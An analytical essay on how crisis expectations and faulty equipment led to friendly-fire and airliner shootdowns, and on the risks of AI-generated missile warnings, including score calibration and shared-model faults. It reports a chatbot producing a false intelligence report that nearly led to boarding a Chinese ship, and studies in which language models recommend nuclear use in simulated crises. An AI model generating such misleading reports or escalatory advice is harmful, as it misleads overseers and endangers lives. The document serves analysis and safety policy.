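### Flight 752: a missile expected from Iraq

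On January 8, 2020, an air-defense unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the United States to strike back.

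The most detailed public analysis is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Its investigators were not neutral, since 55 Canadian citizens died, and they relied partly on classified intelligence that readers can't check. But Iran's investigators said the military's conduct was outside their scope, and Iran has not shared the missile unit's recordings.

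The crew had been led to expect cruise missiles. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard Corps' aerospace force, said that units were on the highest alert, with "fingers … hovering over buttons to fire". He also said that the air-defense network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. The United States never launched a counterstrike, so those warnings were apparently false, but the crew could not have known that and had good reason to think an attack was more likely than usual. However, Hajizadeh is the main source for the warnings, and he had an interest in making the mistake look understandable.

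The unit was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles. Iran's investigators said in their final report that its direction reference was off by 105 degrees. According to an earlier Iranian document reported by the German broadcaster DW, the error was 107 degrees and "initiated a hazard chain". The airport lay southeast of the unit. The Government of Canada's team calculated that an error of that size would have made an airliner climbing away from the airport seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

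Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights leaving Tehran as low, and the risk for flights near or across the Iraqi border as high or very high. The misalignment in effect moved Flight 752 from the low-risk group to the higher-risk one on the operator's screen, so an operator who trusted his display could have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the wrong direction.

Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. A climbing airliner does not behave like an incoming cruise missile. But the team did not know how precisely this SA-15 displayed altitude, and such screens typically show every unidentified object as the same icon. The operator may have ignored the climb, misread it, or never seen it clearly.

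It is also unclear what other checks the operator had. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may be unable to read civilian replies, and the team could not establish whether the vehicle had such equipment. SA-15s are known to carry a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, but Iran has not said whether anyone looked. The vehicle normally needs a crew of three or four, yet Iran's account mentions only the operator, so nobody outside Iran knows whether a colleague disagreed with him.

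### Silence from the command center

According to Iran's timeline, the operator began assessing the target at 6:13:56 and classed it as a threat. At 6:14:19 he tried to describe it to his command center, but the message never arrived. He fired 20 seconds later without the approval that the rules required, and fired again 30 seconds after that. Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but on the official timeline he had 43 seconds between starting his assessment and firing the first missile.

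If his message had not arrived, the operator could infer nothing about the aircraft from the lack of a reply. But if he suspected American jamming, the silence could have looked like another sign of attack, much as an unexplained sensor failure would have under the NORAD rule that Blair described. No public testimony from the operator shows whether he thought this.

The Government of Canada's team found no evidence of jamming. If there was a communication failure, the team thought the more likely cause was that the high alert had generated too many messages for the network or the command center to handle. In that case, the crisis would have raised the operator's expectation of an attack and cut him off from the people best able to correct it.

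The two governments agree on more than the tone of the Canadian report suggests.

| Iran's position | Canadian team's assessment |
|---|---|
| The operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target | Likely, with no evidence of a plan or an order to shoot it down |
| The radar was 105 degrees out of line | Likely, but his commanders should have noticed |
| The error arose when the unit moved 100 meters at 4:54 a.m. | Doubtful, because so short a move would not normally require realignment |
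| The unit was on standby until 6:07 a.m. | Doubtful on a night of maximum alert |
| The operator's message did not get through | Unconfirmed |
| He fired without approval | Nothing contradicts this |
| The risk to flights leaving Tehran was low | A severely flawed judgment |

The dispute about standby matters most for explaining the operator's judgment. If Iran's account is right, Flight 752 was the first airliner to leave the airport after he switched the unit on, because the previous one had left at 5:39. On the Canadian account, the unit had probably been operating for about six hours, during which nine airliners left. At least four of them took off after the move that Iran blames for the misalignment, so they too would have seemed to come from Iraq. If he had watched those contacts prove harmless, he had good reason to doubt that the next one was a missile.

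The expectation of an attack had been there all night, so it does not by itself explain why the operator fired only at this flight. The Canadian team thought it very likely that he had checked earlier flights with his command. If so, perhaps the important difference was that nobody answered when he tried to check this one.

The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing* quotes Iranian investigators as concluding that the aircraft would not have been targeted "if each had not arisen", referring to errors such as the misalignment, the lost message and the unauthorized firing. Their list leaves out the warnings of cruise missiles, which would have made those errors more dangerous. The evidence suggests that the operator had poorer information and a changed belief about the danger, but it doesn't show that expectation distorted what the operator saw. The recordings might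 settle whether it did, as the Aegis tapes partly did for the Vincennes.

### USS Gettysburg: trusting equipment that had failed

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen.

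The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the carrier's group had launched its first attack on the Houthis only hours before the shootdown. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles "earlier than expected". The crew were therefore right to expect missiles and to think that missing one could be disastrous.

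The investigators did use the word "expectation", but about the ship's equipment. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes them as blaming "expectation and false belief" that the ship's IFF and its data link were working properly. The data link, Link 16, which lets ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing outdated replies or failing to match replies to tracks. The War Zone reported that the people on watch did not know about the fault.

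A mistaken belief about equipment can do as much damage as an exaggerated fear of the enemy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system fails to mark 2% of friendly jets as friendly and never marks a missile as friendly. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly jet to appear unmarked. If faults leave half of the friendly jets unmarked, a missile is only twice as likely to appear that way. With prior odds of 1 missile to 10 friendly jets, a crew unaware of the faults would put the probability that an unmarked contact is a missile at 83%, when the correct figure is 17%.

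Observers on the cruiser also mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, Air Force Times reported. That belief would have left them almost no harmless explanation for a contact approaching the carrier. The ship's displays showed the two jets as "unknown". The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Poor coordination made that mistake easier to make. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defense, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike. That night's air-defense plan did not reach every unit. After the Houthis responded, commanders switched some of the returning strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and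 restored the coverage only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble.

The Navy did not think these failures excused the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators judged it wrong given all the information available to him, and they also faulted the crew for missing red flags and relying too much on the ship's technology. At about the time of the shots, the strike group's legal adviser noticed that a supposed cruise missile was showing as a "blue", or friendly, track. At least one display in the group was therefore correct, although this does not establish that the captain could see it in time.

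U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. The summary doesn't mention the Houthi attack as a cause, which may understate its role. The cruiser's IFF had been faulty for weeks without the crew firing on an American jet, and the new factor that night was a real missile attack. But the cruiser had also spent most of those weeks away from the carrier, so its crew had fewer friendly jets to misidentify.

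The published findings are strong evidence of poorer information and bad coordination. They also make it likely that operators expected an attack more than usual, since missiles really were coming. They do not show that this expectation made anyone misread a speed or an altitude, as it may have done for some of the Vincennes crew. The redacted passages could contain such evidence, but the result is not a reason to assume they do.

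### Two cases without a known reading

Early on March 2, 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during a war between the United States and Iran. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot down the jets by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM did not explain what caused the mistake, because the investigation was still under way.

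Unnamed officials told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace (The Aviationist, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026). The defense publisher Janes said the claim that one fighter shot down all three jets was uncorroborated.

If three ground batteries fired separately, three crews made the same mistake, and investigators would have to look for a shared cause, such as a faulty data link or a common warning. If one pilot fired three times, there may have been only one misidentification. A pilot also has different evidence from a battery crew, perhaps including a view of the other aircraft. The official statement establishes that the Kuwaitis were under attack and made a mistake, but not what the shooter saw or believed, so it isn't yet clear whether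 the mistake came from changed belief or poorer information.

There is a similar gap in what is known about Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243. It was trying to reach Grozny, in southern Russia, on December 25, 2024, when something damaged it. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In a preliminary report in February 2025, Kazakhstan's investigators said metal objects from outside had damaged the aircraft, but did not say whose they were. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, had already blamed fire from Russian territory, which he considered unintentional.

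In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air-defense missiles had exploded near the aircraft. He said that Ukrainian drones had been in the area and that the Russian system had suffered technical faults. Both explanations come from the government responsible for the missiles. The drones would have given the missile crew reason to expect an attack, and the faults could have given them worse information. Without the crew's testimony or radar data, nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, since the missiles might have been meant for something else.

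### When a scare changes what radar shows

A scare can also produce more warning signals without changing how anyone interprets them. In early February 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. Fighters then shot down three smaller objects, over Alaska on February 10, Canada's Yukon on February 11 and Lake Huron on February 12. To the public, this looked like a sudden wave of intrusions.

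General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, gave a different explanation on February 12. NORAD had adjusted its radars' "velocity gates", which filter out slow-moving objects. Such a filter relies on the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when a radio wave bounces off something moving toward or away from the radar:

frequency shift = 2 × speed toward or away from the radar ÷ wavelength

At a wavelength of 23 centimeters, an aircraft approaching the radar at 200 meters per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 1,700 hertz, while an object drifting toward the radar at 10 meters per second shifts it by about 87 hertz. The ground, rain, flocks of birds and balloons all produce small shifts. Displaying all these echoes would overwhelm operators, so the radar's software discards echoes from objects moving toward or away from it below a chosen speed. This filter makes sense for a system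 designed to detect bombers and cruise missiles, but it also removes most balloons.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 slow objects drift through a radar's view each day and the filter removes 99.9% of them, so operators see two. If engineers relax the filter to remove only 99%, operators see 20, though nothing in the sky has changed and nobody has become more suspicious. A crew that compared the new count with the old one would wrongly conclude that intrusions had multiplied.

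Relaxing the filter was still a reasonable response. VanHerck had admitted on February 6 that NORAD had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons. The balloon showed that slow objects could matter, so it was worth investigating more harmless ones, at least for a time. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said that closer scrutiny of the airspace, including the radar changes, might at least partly explain the increase.

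On February 16, President Joe Biden said the intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Nothing then tied them to China's balloon program or suggested that they were surveillance craft from another country. He also said there was no evidence that the number of objects in the sky had suddenly increased. A hobby club in Illinois had lost contact with one of its small balloons, which was forecast to be near the Yukon on the day of the second shootdown.

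Officials justified the shootdowns mainly by the danger to civilian aircraft, a reason that would also apply to a stray weather balloon, so the shootdowns do not show that officials took the objects for an attack. After a large balloon had crossed the country in full view of the public, the government may also have lowered its threshold for shooting at objects it could not identify. The best-supported change in February 2023 is a wider search, and the later assessment of the objects does not show that radar operators misread them.

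The European drone sightings of autumn 2025 followed a similar sequence. In September, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and less than two weeks later reported drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours. Reports from other airports and military bases followed. Some may have been of real drones, but publicity also leads more people to watch the sky, and a witness who sees a light at night can't tell how high it is, how fast it is moving or what it is.

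The Polish incursion gave Europeans a sound reason to take such reports more seriously. But totals of reported sightings do not show what share were unfounded, because they combine confirmed drones with misidentified aircraft, stars and unresolved cases. It would be more useful to compare the share of reports that investigators confirmed in the periods before and after September. If reports rose but the confirmed share stayed the same, more drones or more watchers could explain the rise. If the confirmed share fell sharply, people had probably started reporting weaker evidence.

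## What changes when the alert comes from an AI system?

Older displays showed crews a sensor reading, such as a bright spot over Montana or a track at 11,000 feet. An AI system can instead show them a conclusion, such as "ballistic missile, 99%". That figure may be based on the sensor alone, or it may already include the latest intelligence about the crisis. Depending on how engineers trained the software, it could mean that an attack is almost certain or that the chance of one is about one in a hundred.

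### What is in service and what is planned

Machine learning is already part of American missile warning, though little is public about what it does there. Oxford (2025) reported for the news site Space War that in September 2025 the Space Force accepted new data-processing software for a warning squadron in Colorado. The developer, SciTec, says the software has AI and machine learning "throughout the stack". This vendor description does not establish whether a model ever labels a launch as a threat or only cleans up the picture before a person looks at it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and discusses what AI could add to them.

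Militaries have gone further in using AI for intelligence and targeting. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify targets, and it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Central Command also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Ukraine uses systems such as Delta to combine battlefield sensor data. These are not missile-warning systems, but similar tools can help produce the strategic warning that crews use to judge how worried to be.

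Rhombus Power, a US contractor, sells predictions of attacks. Fortune (2024) reported that it used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast can't show whether events the company rates at 80% happen 80% of the time. The company says it also alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the US military is also adding AI to systems meant to predict nuclear launches.

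Other projects are still ideas or trials. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, gives a tool for instantly identifying missile types as an example of what a warning unit could have. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026) describes a two-week exercise that experimented with AI in command and control but did not put a system into service.

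### What a score of 99% means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of each category, because a classifier would learn little about attacks from examples that included almost none. Suppose half of the training examples were attacks and the classifier gives a new track a score of 99%. If the scores are well calibrated for the training examples, 99 of every 100 training examples with that score were attacks. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the signal alone accounts for the final odds of 99 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 99.

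No crew works in a world where half of all tracks are attacks. If the true prior probability is 1 in 10,000, the posterior odds are about 99 to 10,000, which is a probability of about 1%. The general correction replaces the training odds with the real ones:

corrected odds = (score ÷ (1 − score)) × (true prior odds ÷ training odds)

The table applies it to three scores from the same classifier, using the calm and crisis priors from the earlier worked example.

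| Score on the screen | Likelihood ratio | Posterior in calm | Posterior in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 99.99% | About 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 99.9999% | About 1 million | 9% | 99% |

A display that rounds to whole numbers would show the last two scores as 100%, even though in a crisis one means an even chance of an attack and the other means an attack is almost certain.

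The correction also depends on how common attacks were in the training data. If only 1 in 10 training examples were attacks, a score of 99% would imply a likelihood ratio of 891 and a crisis posterior of about 8%. If the developers kept attacks at 1 in 10,000, the 99% score would already be correct for the crisis, and a crew that lowered it to 1% would probably dismiss a real attack. Operators therefore need more than a warning that AI scores are exaggerated. They need to know the proportion of attacks in the training data, or the software has to correct the score for them.

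The scores that would matter most are the hardest to test. Testers would have to show a classifier about 30,000 harmless events, with none scoring 99.99% or more, to be 95% confident that it gives such scores to fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless events. Peacetime operations can supply harmless events, but nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack. Examples of attacks therefore have to come from test launches and simulations, and a real attack may not look like them.

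### Counting the crisis twice

A program that combines sensor data with political intelligence might display the 47% from the earlier example, which already accounts for the crisis. An operator who mistook it for a pure sensor reading would adjust for the crisis again and arrive at 99.9%.

An operator and a commander can make the same mistake between them, but the commander can ask what the operator allowed for. When the alert comes from software, there may be nobody to ask. The crisis could affect a model's output indirectly, through the number of enemy units on alert or the wording of an intelligence summary, even if no engineer intended it to, and a crew with three minutes to respond is unlikely to find out.

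Operators can also make the opposite error. If they assume that the software has accounted for the crisis when it hasn't, they will leave the probability at 0.09% when it should be 47%. Neither always adjusting nor never adjusting is safe, so the display has to show which prior the software used.

Launch predictions like those Rhombus sells are strategic warning, even if they look like alarms to a crew. They belong in the crew's prior estimate of how likely a launch is. If the warning software has already used a prediction that the crew also receives, the crew can count the same intelligence twice.

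According to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, Erin Dumbacher warned in Foreign Affairs that deepfakes (convincing fabricated videos or recordings) could lead an AI-supported intelligence platform to falsely report an enemy mobilization. An operator who had seen the same deepfake on the news would then have two reasons for alarm that both came from one fabricated video.

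### When war changes the data

The correction formula assumes that attacks and harmless events look as they did in training and only their proportions have changed. In a war, their appearance also changes. Jamming distorts radar returns, an enemy launches decoys built to resemble missiles, and aircraft fly unusual routes. Suppose harmless events score 99% ten times as often in wartime as in training. The likelihood ratio falls from 99 to about 10, and the crisis posterior falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the screen still shows 99%.

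A basic classifier has to assign probabilities that add up to 100% across the categories its designers gave it, so it can be very confident about a picture that is unlike any of its training examples and that a person could notice is strange. Engineers can add a test for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to choose how much unfamiliarity to tolerate. A setting that rarely interrupts the crew in peacetime might reject much of the data in a war.

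The software can also miss attacks. It could give a low score to a new missile or an unusual trajectory, and an adversary who knows roughly how the classifier works could design an attack that would also score low.

Retraining warning software during a war would help it adapt, but could also build its crews' expectations into it. New training examples need labels, and when nobody can establish what a track was, the only available label may be the crew's judgment. If frightened operators label doubtful tracks as hostile, the next version will give similar tracks higher scores. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* says that the company's Next Generation Interceptor, a missile-defense weapon, is meant to learn continuously from flight and sensor data to improve its guidance. Those data would show whether the interceptor had hit its target, but warning software would rarely get such clear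 feedback.

### Two sensors, one model

Dual phenomenology gives much less protection if one model processes the data from both the satellites and the radars, because a fault in the model can cause errors in both sets of data at once.

In the earlier example, two independent sensors would both raise a false alarm in the same hour about once in 127 years, and together they gave a likelihood ratio of 900,000. If both sensors relied on the same AI model, and a fault in it made them both falsely report an attack once in ten years, the combined ratio would fall to about 66,000. The probability that a joint alarm in a crisis is false would rise from about 1% to 13%. A fault that appears once a decade would probably go undetected in testing before the software went into service.

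Text can create the same illusion of agreement. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* imagines a military exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarizes the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. The label "exercise" disappears along the way, and an officer receives three consistent documents about an event that never happened. The example is hypothetical, but NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 also began with a simulated attack. Officers could check that alarm against satellites and radars the simulation had not affected, but they would have had no such check if one model had produced every feed from the same contaminated data.

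### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews acted on automated classifications long before modern machine learning. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in March 2003 fired after its computer labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the two shootdowns to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They add that the Army's established practice was to default to the automated settings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also links the shootdowns to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that should have raised doubts about it.

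The crew that shot down the Tornado fits that definition only partly. They had little time or evidence to challenge the computer, and their training had taught them to trust it. A crew trained this way could follow its training perfectly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's bias from an organization's instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and the second seems at least as important here.

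Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as the opposite mistake, in which a crew rejected a correct machine identification of an airliner. This claim goes further than the Navy's investigation, which describes people assigning the labels and does not report that the computer identified the aircraft as an airliner. The crew would still have done better to trust the recorded altitude.

### Do people defer to the machine?

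In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from three features, such as the shape of the tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

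In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves, the researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

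The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The trial counts cast doubt on this conclusion. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets completed about 520 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to have excluded almost none. Many cadets who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

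Even the more reliable result, that cadets followed wrong advice less often, may not apply to warning crews. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. A warning system would have to be right far more often to enter service. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a system classify thousands of launches correctly would have good reason to trust it and little practice in recognizing its errors.

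*Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes an older experiment with more reliable advice. In it, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would fly too close together, some without help and some with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice improved their accuracy and wrong advice reduced it. Based on their model, the researchers suggested that advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer, so people still had to look at the aircraft before deciding.

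Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's advice, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not reported. The West Point experiment could not test the second kind of error, because participants always answered before receiving advice. That error could be the more dangerous one for a warning crew, because if operators stop searching the sensor data themselves when the software normally finds every launch, an attack it misses may go unnoticed.

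Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5%) as when it was still being tested (4.6%). It made little difference whether the source was an AI or a human. An honest statement of how well a system has performed may therefore help operators more than a label saying that AI produced the alert.

None of these experiments varied political tension. They show that people sometimes follow bad advice, but not whether people would do so more often when the advice seemed to confirm their fear of an attack.

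### A false report in wartime

In the clearest recent case of AI misleading a military in wartime, American forces received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. This happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account in detail, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report.

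Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war." All of CNN's sources were anonymous. A Defense Department official, replying to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, declined to discuss specific reports. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

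The report's standard format probably made the error harder to catch, because officers would assume that an analyst had weighed the sources, when a chatbot had done much of that work. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that the US government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that all this happened under direct human supervision. People stopped the operation, but only after it had begun.

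The war may have contributed, since officials fighting Iran would have been alert to nuclear shipments, but nothing published shows what the analyst asked or whether a similar report would have met more doubt in peacetime. The false information about the Chinese ship came from within Special Operations Command. In August 2026 the command's head, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned instead about hostile actors, who he said were using simple AI tools to undermine leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

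### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models on nuclear crises much more than on warning signals. The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on questions based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. It answered each version five times, with the options in random order.

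In three of the eight models, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The other five showed no significant change. The country the model was advising made a larger difference. Averaged across models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate.

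The models also often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who distrusted the first answer could ask again until he got the one he wanted. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, although in only 1.9% of its answers.

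In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models led opposing states through long simulated crises. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it would otherwise lose at a deadline. Twice, a rule that randomly worsened some moves changed the move it had chosen into all-out nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

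All of these studies test what models advise a government to do. None tests whether a model would judge a particular sensor reading to be an attack, and that can't be inferred from its advice. Telling a model that a state's survival is at stake makes a missed attack more harmful, so its advice could become more forceful because its threshold for acting is lower, even if it would interpret a radar track the same way.

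Researchers could test whether tension changes a model's reading of a warning signal by giving it the same ambiguous track after a calm briefing and after a tense one, and asking how likely an attack is. They could also test for anchoring, in which an early figure pulls later estimates toward it, by including an earlier officer's estimate. There appear to be no published studies of either kind, so the claim that language models would misread warning signals in a crisis is plausible but untested.

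### Would software resist a crew's expectations?

Political tension would arguably affect some software less than it affects human operators. A classifier that receives only radar data and does not change between updates will give the same track the same score in a quiet month and on the first night of a war. It does not get tired or misremember an altitude. A program that compared the Vincennes crew's spoken reports with the ship's own data could have shown immediately that the aircraft was climbing.

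However, ignoring the political situation also means ignoring useful evidence. The Soviet computer that gave Petrov's alarm its highest reliability rating did not factor in fear of war or how a war would start. Petrov had a theory of how one would start, and it helped him doubt the alarm. When a classifier uses only sensor data, someone else should make such judgments, which works only if the crew knows that the classifier's output leaves them out.

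Human expectations can also shape software before it processes its first track. Analysts label the training examples, and commanders choose the score that triggers an alarm. If they do this while worried about a recent missed attack, the software will still reflect that worry long after they have moved to other jobs. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify human blind spots and overload decision-makers with information during a crisis.

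An error in shared software would also spread further. Only one of about thirty Soviet command centers obeyed the false order of the mid-1970s, but thirty centers running the same software might all have accepted it or all rejected it. Shared software would let engineers correct a fault everywhere at once, which is impossible with thirty separate crews, but they would have to discover it first.

A fixed classifier that uses only sensor data is probably less vulnerable to expectation than a tired crew, at least in conditions like those of its training. A language model that is given the day's intelligence before interpreting a track lacks this protection because its input includes information about the crisis. Systems that combine the two would be the hardest to judge, since an operator could mistake the language model's conclusion for the classifier's.

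### Keeping the sensor evidence separate

The most direct way to prevent double counting is to display the likelihood ratio, the prior and the posterior separately. A commander who disagreed with the prior could then replace it without changing the sensor evidence. This would take training, since few people think naturally in likelihood ratios. The ratio would also look more precise than it is if nobody had tested it in realistic conditions.

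Showing operators the raw evidence lets them catch some errors they would miss if they saw only a score. Someone who has already read "missile, 99%" may see a missile in an ambiguous picture, so one operator could record an interpretation before the score appears, if there is time. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that designs best reduce automation bias when they encourage people to verify the output independently, while oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Reading a page about the model's reasoning would probably be a poor use of time for a crew with only three minutes.

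Testers should measure calibration with jamming, decoys, heavy air traffic and damaged equipment, and should share within the organization separate results for those conditions. An average over a mostly peaceful year could look excellent but be little help in predicting calibration on the first night of a war. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* also recommends deliberately introducing faults to see whether people and systems catch them, and attaching a lasting record of origin to every exercise report. Such a record might have exposed the report about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off.

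Military organizations should also keep at least one sensor channel that does not pass through the shared model. In the example of the faulty shared model, a joint alarm in a crisis had an 87% probability of being real. Suppose a separate channel detects 90% of attacks and is in a position to see the missile. If it detects nothing, the probability falls to about 40%. If it reports an attack, and that report has a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability rises to 99.8%. The channel requires money and trained operators, and it may be less sensitive than the AI-processed channels. Commanders would need to decide in advance what to do when its reading conflicts with the others, or they might overrule it in a crisis.

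### What human control covers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. North Korea and Israel are the exceptions. US President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made matching statements. These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles on its own authority, but they don't limit how much of the warning that reaches a leader may come from a machine.

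The 2022 American policy is broader than most. It promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out, which could include early warning. But it does not specify what that person must be able to check. If an officer sees "99%" and presses a button to confirm it, a human is in the loop, even if the correct figure is 1% and nothing on the screen shows the error. According to Dnes.bg, Dumbacher argues that governments should keep humans in control of early warning itself.

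By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a separate political declaration on military AI, under which governments should train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, and reduce the risk of automation bias. That training would help a crew question a doubtful score, but the crew still would not know whether the score already accounted for the crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for new ways AI could make them fail. Such a review could require developers to document the training odds, the intelligence sources and any models that several sensors share. A promise about the final launch decision does not require developers to disclose any of this.
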